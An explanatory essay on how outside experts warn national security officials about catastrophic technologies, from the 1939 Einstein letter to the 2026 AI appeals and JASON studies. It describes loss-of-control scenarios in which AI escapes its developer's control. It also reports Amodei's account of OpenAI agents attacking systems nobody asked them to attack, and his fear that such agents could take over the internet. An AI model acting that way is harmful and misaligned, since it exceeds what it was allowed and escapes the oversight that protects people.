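# How national security communities come to engage with catastrophic technology risks

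## Who the national security community is and how outside warnings reach it

A national security community consists of the officials, military staff, intelligence officers, legislators and experts outside government who work on threats to a state. Since 1939, when physicists began trying to interest governments in the atomic bomb, people outside that community have tried to warn it about technologies that could cause death or disruption on a national or global scale. The early warnings concerned nuclear weapons, and later ones concerned biological weapons. In the 2020s, much of the effort has gone into warning about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the people who give these warnings are scientists, company executives and campaigners. They depend on a fairly small number of channels, which are regular routes for reaching officials, such as briefings and advisory bodies.

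### Members

The United States is the best-documented case. The National Security Council (NSC), a committee that Congress created in 1947 to advise the President, is the top body in its national security community. The White House memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) sets out the council's present form. The voting members are the President, the Vice President and other senior officials, including the secretaries of State, Defense, the Treasury and Energy. The Director of National Intelligence, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the country's most senior military officer normally attend as non-voting advisers.

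Three levels of committee consider a policy question before it reaches the President. Officials at about the rank of assistant secretary write the options, the deputy heads of departments review them, and the department heads, known as principals, either agree on a course or pass the dispute up to the President. Kelly Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped manage this process under President Obama, writes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that officials traditionally settle a matter at the lowest level they can. If so, an outsider with a technical warning probably has more to gain from approaching the assistant secretary, or the NSC staff member who drafts the paper, than a cabinet member.

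Since 2025, practice has moved away from that design. Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, reports that the NSC staff fell below 50 policy experts by June 2025 and that regular meetings at assistant-secretary level never resumed. Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until the White House dismissed her, so her account is not neutral. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the staff under President Trump at roughly 150, though totals depend on whether they include administrative and Situation Room staff. Adams-Smith agrees with Curlee on the direction of change, and adds that an informal circle of relatives, envoys and business advisers has gained the influence that the formal process lost. For someone outside government, knowing a member of that circle may now be more useful than getting time on a committee's schedule.

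The departments sit below the council. The Department of Defense, which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, runs the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts 18 intelligence organisations, nine of them inside that department. The Service's *Congress and National Security* (2024) explains that Congress shares national security powers with the President under the Constitution. Congressional committees on armed services, intelligence and appropriations question officials, write law and grant money. Contractors build the weapons and supply much of the software. Think tanks, whose staff often move in and out of government, write studies for all of these groups.

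Britain has similar institutions, but power is more concentrated in the executive. Its National Security Council is a committee of ministers under the Prime Minister, and the Joint Intelligence Committee produces assessments agreed across government. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies, but the Prime Minister nominates its members, and Parliament does not rewrite the defence budget line by line as Congress does. A campaigner who fails to persuade ministers and senior civil servants therefore has fewer other people to approach. In China, the Communist Party holds the central positions. Xi Jinping chairs both the party's Central National Security Commission and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and no legislative committee independently scrutinises them. Experts who advise on security there mostly work for state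 universities, academies or institutes tied to a ministry, so they are less independent of the government than outside experts in Washington.

### How an issue gets onto the agenda

The National Security Advisor decides what the U.S. National Security Council discusses. Any voting member may propose an agenda item, but the Advisor may leave it off. A warning from outside therefore needs a sponsor among people who are already busy, much of the time with work set by scheduled events.

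The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to present an annual threat assessment to Congress. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told the Senate intelligence committee that the 2026 edition followed the structure of priorities in the President's National Security Strategy (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). (Jay Clayton took over in August 2026, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) The assessment therefore partly reflects an agenda that the White House has already set. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that AI was far more prominent in the 2026 edition than in those of 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, AI's role in election interference and disinformation, much discussed at the 2024 hearing, nearly disappeared from the assessment, although such material had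 continued to spread. The administration had meanwhile dismantled programmes against misinformation. A change in a subject's prominence in these assessments is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it is.

The budget runs on a yearly cycle too. The President sends Congress a request, and the committees amend it. The annual defence authorisation act also carries many instructions. For example, Congress used the act for fiscal year 2017 to cap the NSC's professional staff at 200. Someone who wants a study, an office or a line of funding has to reach the right committee staff while they are drafting, or wait for the next bill.

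Crises interrupt the usual policy schedule. Congress created the NSC partly because it believed that better sharing of information might have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor. A principal can also ask for work outside that schedule. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, which gave the defence secretary, the intelligence director and several agencies tasks with deadlines. Officials under such an order must find answers quickly, so an expert with a usable proposal has an opening that may not have existed a month earlier.

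### Secrecy and clearances

A scientist without a security clearance can tell an official almost anything, but the official is not allowed to share classified information in return. As a result, the scientist often cannot learn whether the government already knows of the danger, has dismissed it for a good reason, or has never considered it.

American agencies classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to whether its release would cause damage, serious damage or "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Information about intelligence sources and methods falls into a further category, Sensitive Compartmented Information, which has stricter rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a federal agency must sponsor a candidate for a security clearance. An investigator then examines the candidate's background,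 and the agency decides whether to grant the clearance. With narrow exceptions, the candidate must be a US citizen. This rule matters especially in AI, where much of the expertise is in private companies and many researchers come from abroad.

Even then, a clearance only makes its holder eligible. To see a particular document the holder must also show a "need to know" its contents. This explains how so large a population can keep its members apart: according to ClearanceJobs (2022), 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, of whom 1.3 million held Top Secret clearances. Waiting times are hard to predict. In a review of seven agencies, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found 63 per cent of 305 official statistics inaccurate or incomplete, and much of the published data for 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took. (GAO, the Government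 Accountability Office, is Congress's auditor.)

Legislators need no clearance, since they hold office under the Constitution, but their staff do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a member of the House of Representatives may have two cleared personal staff, and a senator may have two, or three if on certain committees. The House member's personal staff may not have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, so the member cannot discuss the most sensitive intelligence with anyone in the personal office. For some covert operations, the executive may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.

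Secrecy also keeps information from some insiders. The 2025 memorandum on the NSC allows officials to be excluded from a meeting on grounds of secrecy. Adams-Smith notes that Harry Truman, while Vice President, did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

### Catastrophic technology risk

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes death or disruption on a national or global scale, by attack, accident or loss of control. The difference between "catastrophic" and "existential" matters a good deal to officials, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the two by states' ability to respond. It defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and at first exceeds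 the state's ability to manage it, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. CNAS urges security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which it considers less speculative, nearer in time, and often variants of dangers they already handle.

Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, accepts that nuclear war might kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries, but sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives. He reviews the proposed routes to extinction (a burning atmosphere, worldwide fallout, the loss of the ozone layer, nuclear winter) and suspects that some advocates of disarmament exaggerated them to be more persuasive. His confidence is a little surprising, because the same article stresses how poorly anyone understands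 nuclear winter. Still, anybody bringing an extinction warning to a defence ministry can expect to meet the same suspicion.

Officials also have little evidence for estimating how likely such events are. Scouras cites a survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, published in 2005, in which 79 respondents gave estimates from 0 to 100 per cent for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Even people who had managed the same emergency disagreed. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in a hundred.

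In an attack, somebody uses the technology to do harm, as when a terrorist group makes a pathogen with an AI system's help. With AI, this is usually called misuse. In an accident, nobody intends the harm; CNAS gives the example of AI in a military command system setting off an exchange of weapons that nobody ordered. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily stop them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through one loss of control scenario and two that involve hostile people: the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and the use of a public model to develop a biological weapon. The distinction matters in practice because an intelligence service can look for a thief or a terrorist with methods it already has, but it has no foreign adversary to watch when a system escapes its developer's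 control.

### Five levels of influence

Advocates tend to report success when an official has listened to them. That is only one of five results that engagement can have, and each needs its own evidence:

- Attention: AI takes up far more of the 2026 threat assessment than of the 2024 one.
- Changed belief: Jerome Wiesner, after directing the staff of a major study of American defences, became convinced that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life in a nuclear war.
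- A new organisation: Congress responded to COVID-19 by creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness, whose director has a seat on the NSC.
- Money: after the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs against biological and similar attacks.
- A changed decision: in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit their missile defences.

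These do not have to come in order, and an official may be alarmed and change nothing. Curlee writes that before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned President Trump that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipping. The strikes went ahead without clear planning for a closure, and Iran then closed the strait. The President paid attention to the warning but seems not to have believed it, since Curlee cites CNN's reporting that the White House badly underestimated Iran's willingness to act.

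One administration can evidently worry about keeping control of AI and still decide to move faster. In March 2026 Gabbard told senators that it would be critical for humans to remain in control of AI and of machines that might act autonomously against Americans' interests. Less than three months later, NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Wasil and colleagues included a similar possibility in their loss-of-control scenario, where fictional officials know the argument about runaway AI progress and do not dismiss it, but rank it below China. Judging how closely real officials resemble them requires survey evidence.

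Two terms from political science help explain how a warning moves from one level to another. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, share policy aims, and have knowledge that officials rely on. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits one such American community with the ideas behind the 1972 treaty. He notes that it was made up of several factions with common rivals, so members of an epistemic community need not agree on everything. Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

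### The channels

The main channels, in the order in which they follow, are:

- letters to leaders and private meetings with them;
- standing science advisers and the studies that governments commission;
- closed briefings for officials and legislators;
- tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis, along with war games and fiction;
- Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different states;
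- networks of think tanks, funders and fellowships, and the people who move between them and government;
- joint testing of AI models by governments and the companies that build them.

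## Letters and private meetings with leaders

An expert who writes to a head of government, or talks to one in private, skips the committees where most policy starts. A president can order in an afternoon what an assistant secretary might need months to clear with other departments. But staff screen a leader's letters and visitors, so the expert first needs a go-between whom the leader already trusts. The message has to be short, since the leader may give it only a few minutes, and it has to include a request that somebody can carry out. A leader who agrees then hands the matter to an aide or a committee, who may not share the leader's interest.

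### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. When chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he began to fear a German bomb. In July 1939 he and a fellow physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who was a friend of the Belgian royal family. Belgium ruled the Congo, which had the richest known uranium mines, and Szilard hoped that a letter from Einstein would keep the ore away from Germany. At this point the two physicists were not thinking of the American President.

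The plan changed when an acquaintance sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the bank Lehman Brothers who had known President Roosevelt for years. Sachs said the letter should go to the White House and offered to carry it himself. Szilard drafted it, and Einstein signed a version dated 2 August 1939.

In his two-page letter to President Roosevelt, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was now almost certain to be achievable soon, and that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, but one carried into a port by ship could destroy the port. He suggested that the President appoint someone he trusted to keep government departments informed, look after the supply of uranium ore, and help university laboratories find money, partly from private donors. He closed by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium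 from the Czech mines it had taken over.

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Sachs did not get his appointment with Roosevelt until 11 October. He read his own summary aloud because he doubted Roosevelt would study papers left on his desk. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt took the aim to be stopping the Nazis from blowing Americans up, and he told his military aide, General Edwin Watson, that the matter required action.

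The job then went to Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, who formed a uranium committee with one officer from the Army and one from the Navy. Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, attended its first meeting on 21 October. The Army's representative thought that morale won wars and new weapons rarely did, but the committee agreed to spend $6,000, mostly on graphite for an experiment. The money arrived the following February. Briggs sent his report to the White House in November, and Watson filed it. Einstein wrote again in March 1940 to complain about the pace.

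The letter brought attention, a new organisation and a little money within a few months of reaching Roosevelt. The decision to build a bomb took another two years and required a different document.

### The MAUD report

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, might be enough for a bomb. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. The one-kilogram estimate was much too low, but the true figure was still small enough for an aircraft to carry. The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check the idea.

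In its July 1941 report, the British committee estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost around £5 million, and that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Unlike Einstein's letter, the report gave officials figures they could compare with the cost of a bomber fleet and the likely length of the war.

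The MAUD committee's report also nearly stalled when it was handed over. Briggs received the British papers and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the committee, discovered this when he flew to the United States in August 1941, and he urged colleagues at American laboratories to act. The report also reached Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research organisation. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, and the President told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and at what cost. The Army took over construction in 1942.

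Bush was already an official with staff, a budget and regular access to the President, whereas Sachs had to wait weeks for one conversation and could then only ask for another. It is hard to say what would have happened without the 1939 letter. Frisch and Peierls worked independently of it, so the British findings would probably have reached Washington anyway. But the uranium committee's money helped Szilard and Enrico Fermi with the experiments that led to the first reactor. The letter also arguably slowed the bomb by putting Briggs in charge of the subject.

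### Bohr, Franck and the second Einstein letter

According to Byers in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, from 1943 the physicists worried less about a German bomb and more about an arms race after the war. As their fears changed, they went from asking leaders for help to build a weapon to asking for restraint in using it and openness about it.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had better access to leaders than Szilard did. In 1944 admirers arranged for him to see Winston Churchill and Roosevelt. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) summarises a memorandum in which Bohr argued to Roosevelt that nations could avoid an arms race only through a universal agreement, which would require them to share information about their industry and even their military preparations. Bohr suggested that scientists in different countries might make the first unofficial contacts. Roosevelt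 showed interest in talking to Stalin about the bomb, but Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". When Roosevelt and Churchill met in September, they agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched for leaks.

Bohr was asking two leaders in the middle of a war to share a secret with a third, whom one of them deeply distrusted, before the weapon existed. He was a famously indistinct speaker and ill suited to a half-hour appointment, but a clearer speaker would also have struggled to persuade them.

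The Franck Report argued through official channels against a surprise atomic attack on Japanese cities. In May 1945 Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, allowed the physicist James Franck to organise a study of the bomb's social and political implications. Franck's group, which included Szilard, argued that a surprise attack would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations.

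Compton passed the report to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, with a covering letter that weakened it by pointing out that Franck's group had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used against Japan without warning. The question of a demonstration went to a panel of four scientists, including Compton. Von Hippel points out that the committee had asked them whether any demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. They replied that they could propose none that was likely to end the war. The committee's question left out Franck's main concern, the effect on the Soviet Union.

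Stalin gave his bomb programme top priority after Hiroshima, which von Hippel regards as proof that Bohr was right. But Stalin had started the programme in 1943 on the basis of espionage, so a demonstration might have delayed the arms race without preventing it.

Szilard's efforts in 1945 make a useful comparison with 1939 because so much was the same. In March Einstein signed another letter to Roosevelt, asking him to hear Szilard's concerns. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unread. Szilard then tried President Truman, whose staff sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Byrnes thought that possession of the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, and the meeting went badly. In July Szilard and 68 colleagues signed a petition to Truman, but it went up through the Army and he apparently never saw it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists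 Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, none of these early efforts succeeded. Szilard again had Einstein's signature, and by now he had helped to build the bomb he was warning about, but he had no sponsor and his request went against what the government was about to do.

Officials also had a principled reason to resist. Herman Wolk, a historian at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, explained it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962). He argued that scientists know about weapons, but their views on whether to trust the Soviet Union are political and deserve no more weight than anyone else's. This is a fair objection to part of what Bohr and Franck proposed, but it is weaker against their technical claim that other countries would soon be able to build the bomb.

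In 1961, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov told Nikita Khrushchev in person that most of the planned high-yield nuclear tests were unnecessary. Sakharov recalled Khrushchev answering that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. Two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev agreed with Kennedy on a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

### Meselson, Kissinger and biological weapons

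In the summer of 1963, Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. An officer there told him that germ weapons were attractive because they cost far less than nuclear ones. Meselson thought their low cost was the best reason to get rid of them. He reasoned that the United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other states could afford, so it had nothing to gain by showing poorer states a cheap way to kill as many people.

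Meselson and a colleague first organised a petition to President Johnson, which about 5,000 scientists signed, but it changed no policy. In January 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers on chemical and biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, also asked for a review of these weapons, and Kissinger ordered one in May. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence.

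Nixon may have given up biological weapons because the military hardly wanted them, rather than because Meselson was friends with Kissinger. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to one's own side, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack on the country with nuclear weapons. He also needed a peaceable gesture, because critics were attacking American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and an Army nerve agent test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for keeping some biological capability, but they had higher priorities.

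The weapons Nixon kept support the rival explanation. He retained the chemical arsenal, which the services valued more than biological weapons, and renounced only its first use. The policy did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, although Meselson had argued for restricting tear gas. His influence is easier to see in the decision on toxins, which are poisons produced by living organisms. After the November announcement, the Army wanted to keep them, arguing that they counted as chemicals. Meselson wrote a paper against this for Kissinger's staff, and in February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other states. Meselson probably helped bring about a complete and public renunciation of a neglected programme that the Pentagon might otherwise have let shrink quietly.

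Having friends close to a leader was not enough by itself, since Bohr had friends close to both Roosevelt and Churchill and still failed to persuade them. Meselson also asked Nixon to give up little, argued from American self-interest, and did so in the first months of the administration, before it had a policy of its own to defend. These conditions are easier to identify in hindsight than to use for prediction, because historians study the letters that became famous and nobody has a list of those that were filed and ignored.

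### The appeals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The website listed 1,171 signatures on 29 July, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that research.

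The signers were asking for the means to slow down later if necessary, which press accounts often shortened to a call for a slowdown. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz, did so and also called the letter "a deliberate echo" of Einstein's. The statement does not mention Einstein, although one signer compared AI to splitting the atom in a personal comment. The resemblance is also rather weak. Einstein wrote privately, through a go-between, to draw Roosevelt's attention to a weapon that the United States might want. The signers of 2026 asked publicly for the ability to hold back a technology that the White House regards as an advantage over China, which puts them closer to Bohr and Franck. Part of the effort was private. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had discussed with White House officials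 the need to pace development and that his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The pressure rose in September. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning that spread widely. Two days later, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said he had none, and that his concern was what would happen if the United States did not win in AI. The best-known appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 12 September, two days after the president's answer.

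Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he noted that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

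Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day, but Trump did not. KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that on 13 September Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising the matter and said that whoever wins AI, wins. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that he later wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that Vice President Vance was more measured and acknowledged that the technology carries risks.

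David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, made a better argument than Trump's. He wrote that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should slow down and stop pretending to need anyone's permission. The signers of the July letter had anticipated this argument, noting that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone because its competitors would carry on. Sacks's argument holds for the first of Amodei's steps, which needed no permission, but it does not address the second, for which companies need some legal cover, or the third.

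Some people around the President were more worried than he was. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times, in *'It's going to be fine'*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director had shown the most concern, while most of the administration favoured speed. This account rests on one unnamed person whose industry has a stake in the policy. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) gives a plausible explanation for Bessent's concern, since the Treasury already has to deal with failures of the systems that move money between banks. The administration had also reacted to a narrower warning about hacking, a threat that officials already had a duty to deal with. In June, after Anthropic told it about Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, Trump ordered a framework for some government oversight of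 the most advanced models.

Concern among officials did not produce a sponsor for AI safety. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some in the administration wanted to do more about it but did not want to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, said technology executives telephoned the President when they heard of a policy they disliked, and the policy was then changed or dropped. A scientist may hope to reach a leader directly once, but people who want the opposite can also reach that leader, and can do so repeatedly.

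Amodei eventually got his meeting. Trump invited him personally, and they had dinner on 27 September, their first one-to-one meeting. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites a senior official who said that some had advised against a meeting months earlier because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. On 29 September, Trump had lunch with a larger group of technology executives and promised never to stifle AI's growth. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also announced a voluntary accord under which companies would review their systems internally and admit outside reviewers. The executive order he signed that day concerned a new government website, according to NPR. The outside reviews bear some resemblance to Amodei's first step, but there is no evidence that the dinner led to them.

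After the lunch, in a smaller session, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, challenged Amodei's public statements about what AI can do. Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal's account, adds that a plan for an industry self-regulator, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already collapsed after Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected. Unlike Roosevelt, who heard about uranium from Sachs with no rival in the room, Trump heard the warning alongside a rebuttal from Huang, whose company supplies the industry's chips.

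Bessent rejected the appeal that same week, calling the warnings exaggerated and unhelpful, according to Sada El-Balad's report of his interview with Axios. He also said that talks with Beijing had covered uncontrolled AI agents, and that the United States would seek a system with China for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which would serve a small part of the appeal's purpose.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, observes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it contains little about international coordination, the last of the three steps Amodei set out in September. Lifland thinks this is a serious mistake. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement between governments is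 probably unavoidable.

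## Standing science advisers and commissioned studies

Science advisers can reach officials without a go-between because the government has already asked for their opinion. Officials may appoint scientists to a committee that sits for years, or pay an outside organisation for a single study. Either way, the experts get a sponsor and an official reader, which Szilard lacked in 1945, and usually a security clearance. In exchange, they normally have to work on a question the officials have chosen.

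The sponsoring office writes that question into a contract or an order and arranges the clearances and many of the briefings. It also controls who reads the answer. A study often exists in two versions, a classified one for people with a need to know and a shorter one for everyone else. Officials don't have to follow the advice. Even the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires most American advisory committees to have a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings (with exceptions for secret matters), leaves the decisions to officials. Congress can order an agency to produce a study by a certain date.

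The choice of an advisory committee's members can matter as much as the question it is asked. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who were not on the committee, lobbied for the bomb, and three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes the political scientist Robert Gilpin's 1962 explanation of such splits. Some scientists wanted international control of atomic weapons, some accepted an arsenal but resisted ever more powerful bombs, and others thought an arms race unavoidable until the political quarrel behind it ended. Gilpin concluded that governments should set scientists with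 opposing political views against one another, and he favoured contracted studies in which officials and outsiders work together for months.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, President Eisenhower moved an existing group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it and had direct access to Eisenhower. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* lists 18 original members, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. Members kept their jobs at universities and companies and had clearances to read secret plans.

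Eisenhower wanted a second opinion on what the armed services and the weapons laboratories told him. The laboratories, for example, opposed a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 a panel under Bethe concluded that monitors could detect most Soviet tests, though they might miss small underground ones. Eisenhower then proposed technical talks with the Soviet Union. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

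The committee lasted only as long as presidents wanted it. In 1969 several former members testified against President Nixon's planned missile defence system. The next year Richard Garwin, a serving member, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that the White House supported. Garwin thought he could speak publicly about anything he had not learned in confidence, but Nixon's staff expected loyalty from an adviser. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Later presidents have appointed their own science councils, including the one that Sacks co-chairs, but probably none has had as much influence over weapons. The White House ordered a report on AI risks from Sacks's council in October 2026.

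### JASON and the nuclear test ban

JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists, at first nearly all physicists, who have spent part of each summer since 1960 studying problems for government agencies. Members choose new members, which gives the group more independence than most advisory bodies have. Most members hold security clearances. JASON can decline a study but cannot require an agency to request one. The agency pays for each study through a contractor and decides whether to release it.

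In 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests and arguing over how complete the ban should be. The Pentagon wanted to keep the right to set off small explosions, equivalent to up to about 500 tons of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons.) The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, asked JASON whether such tests would add to confidence in the American arsenal.

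The answer depended on how a modern warhead works. A fission bomb called the primary goes off first and sets off a larger secondary stage. As the primary starts to explode, hydrogen gas inside it fuses and releases neutrons that greatly increase the primary's yield, a process called boosting. If boosting fails, the primary may be too weak to set off the secondary.

Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, found that the United States could have high confidence in its weapons, based on more than 1,000 past tests. They accepted that a 500-ton test could show whether boosting had begun, and so give some assurance about a primary with rebuilt parts. But parts age and need replacing over decades, so the tests would have to continue for as long as the weapons existed, and the treaty would no longer be a complete ban. They thought tests below the yield at which boosting starts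 had little value, and that results at up to 100 tons might be misleading. They did not expect a really serious fault, but one might require a test above 10,000 tons, far more than the Pentagon was asking for. Given these findings, there was little reason for a compromise treaty that allowed small explosions. The panel concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban if it kept the usual right to withdraw when its supreme national interest required it, and if it steadily funded a programme to study and maintain the weapons without explosions.

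The Energy Department cleared the summary for release on 4 August, and on 11 August Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. The Arms Control Association credits the study with a large effect on his decision to sign the treaty in 1996. The timing supports this view, as does the panel's membership. Four of the panel's 14 members were veterans of the weapons laboratories, whom the Pentagon could not easily dismiss as amateurs. But Clinton had other reasons. In May, states without nuclear weapons had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, on the understanding that a test ban would follow by 1996. France, under heavy criticism for planning new tests, came out for a complete ban the day before Clinton did. JASON most likely influenced the decision by giving a president who already wanted a ban an answer to the main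 technical objection. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999.

The study also favoured its sponsor's budget. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, had already criticised JASON's earlier review of the maintenance programme. He pointed out that the Energy Department had not asked which of its projects were essential or worth their cost, and that Sidney Drell, who chaired both reviews, and other members had close ties to the department. These criticisms do not make the physics wrong, but a sponsor that does not ask about cost is unlikely to learn that it is spending too much.

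### JASON on artificial general intelligence

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON about artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that could do any intellectual task a human can. The office hoped to develop AGI so that robots and software could cope with unpredictable surroundings. Three of its four questions were about whether the science was ready. The last was about a 2015 public letter signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what people wanted.

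Seventeen people, most of them academics or government researchers, gave the group unclassified briefings over three days. They included Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for warning about advanced AI. None came from OpenAI or DeepMind, which were openly trying to build AGI.

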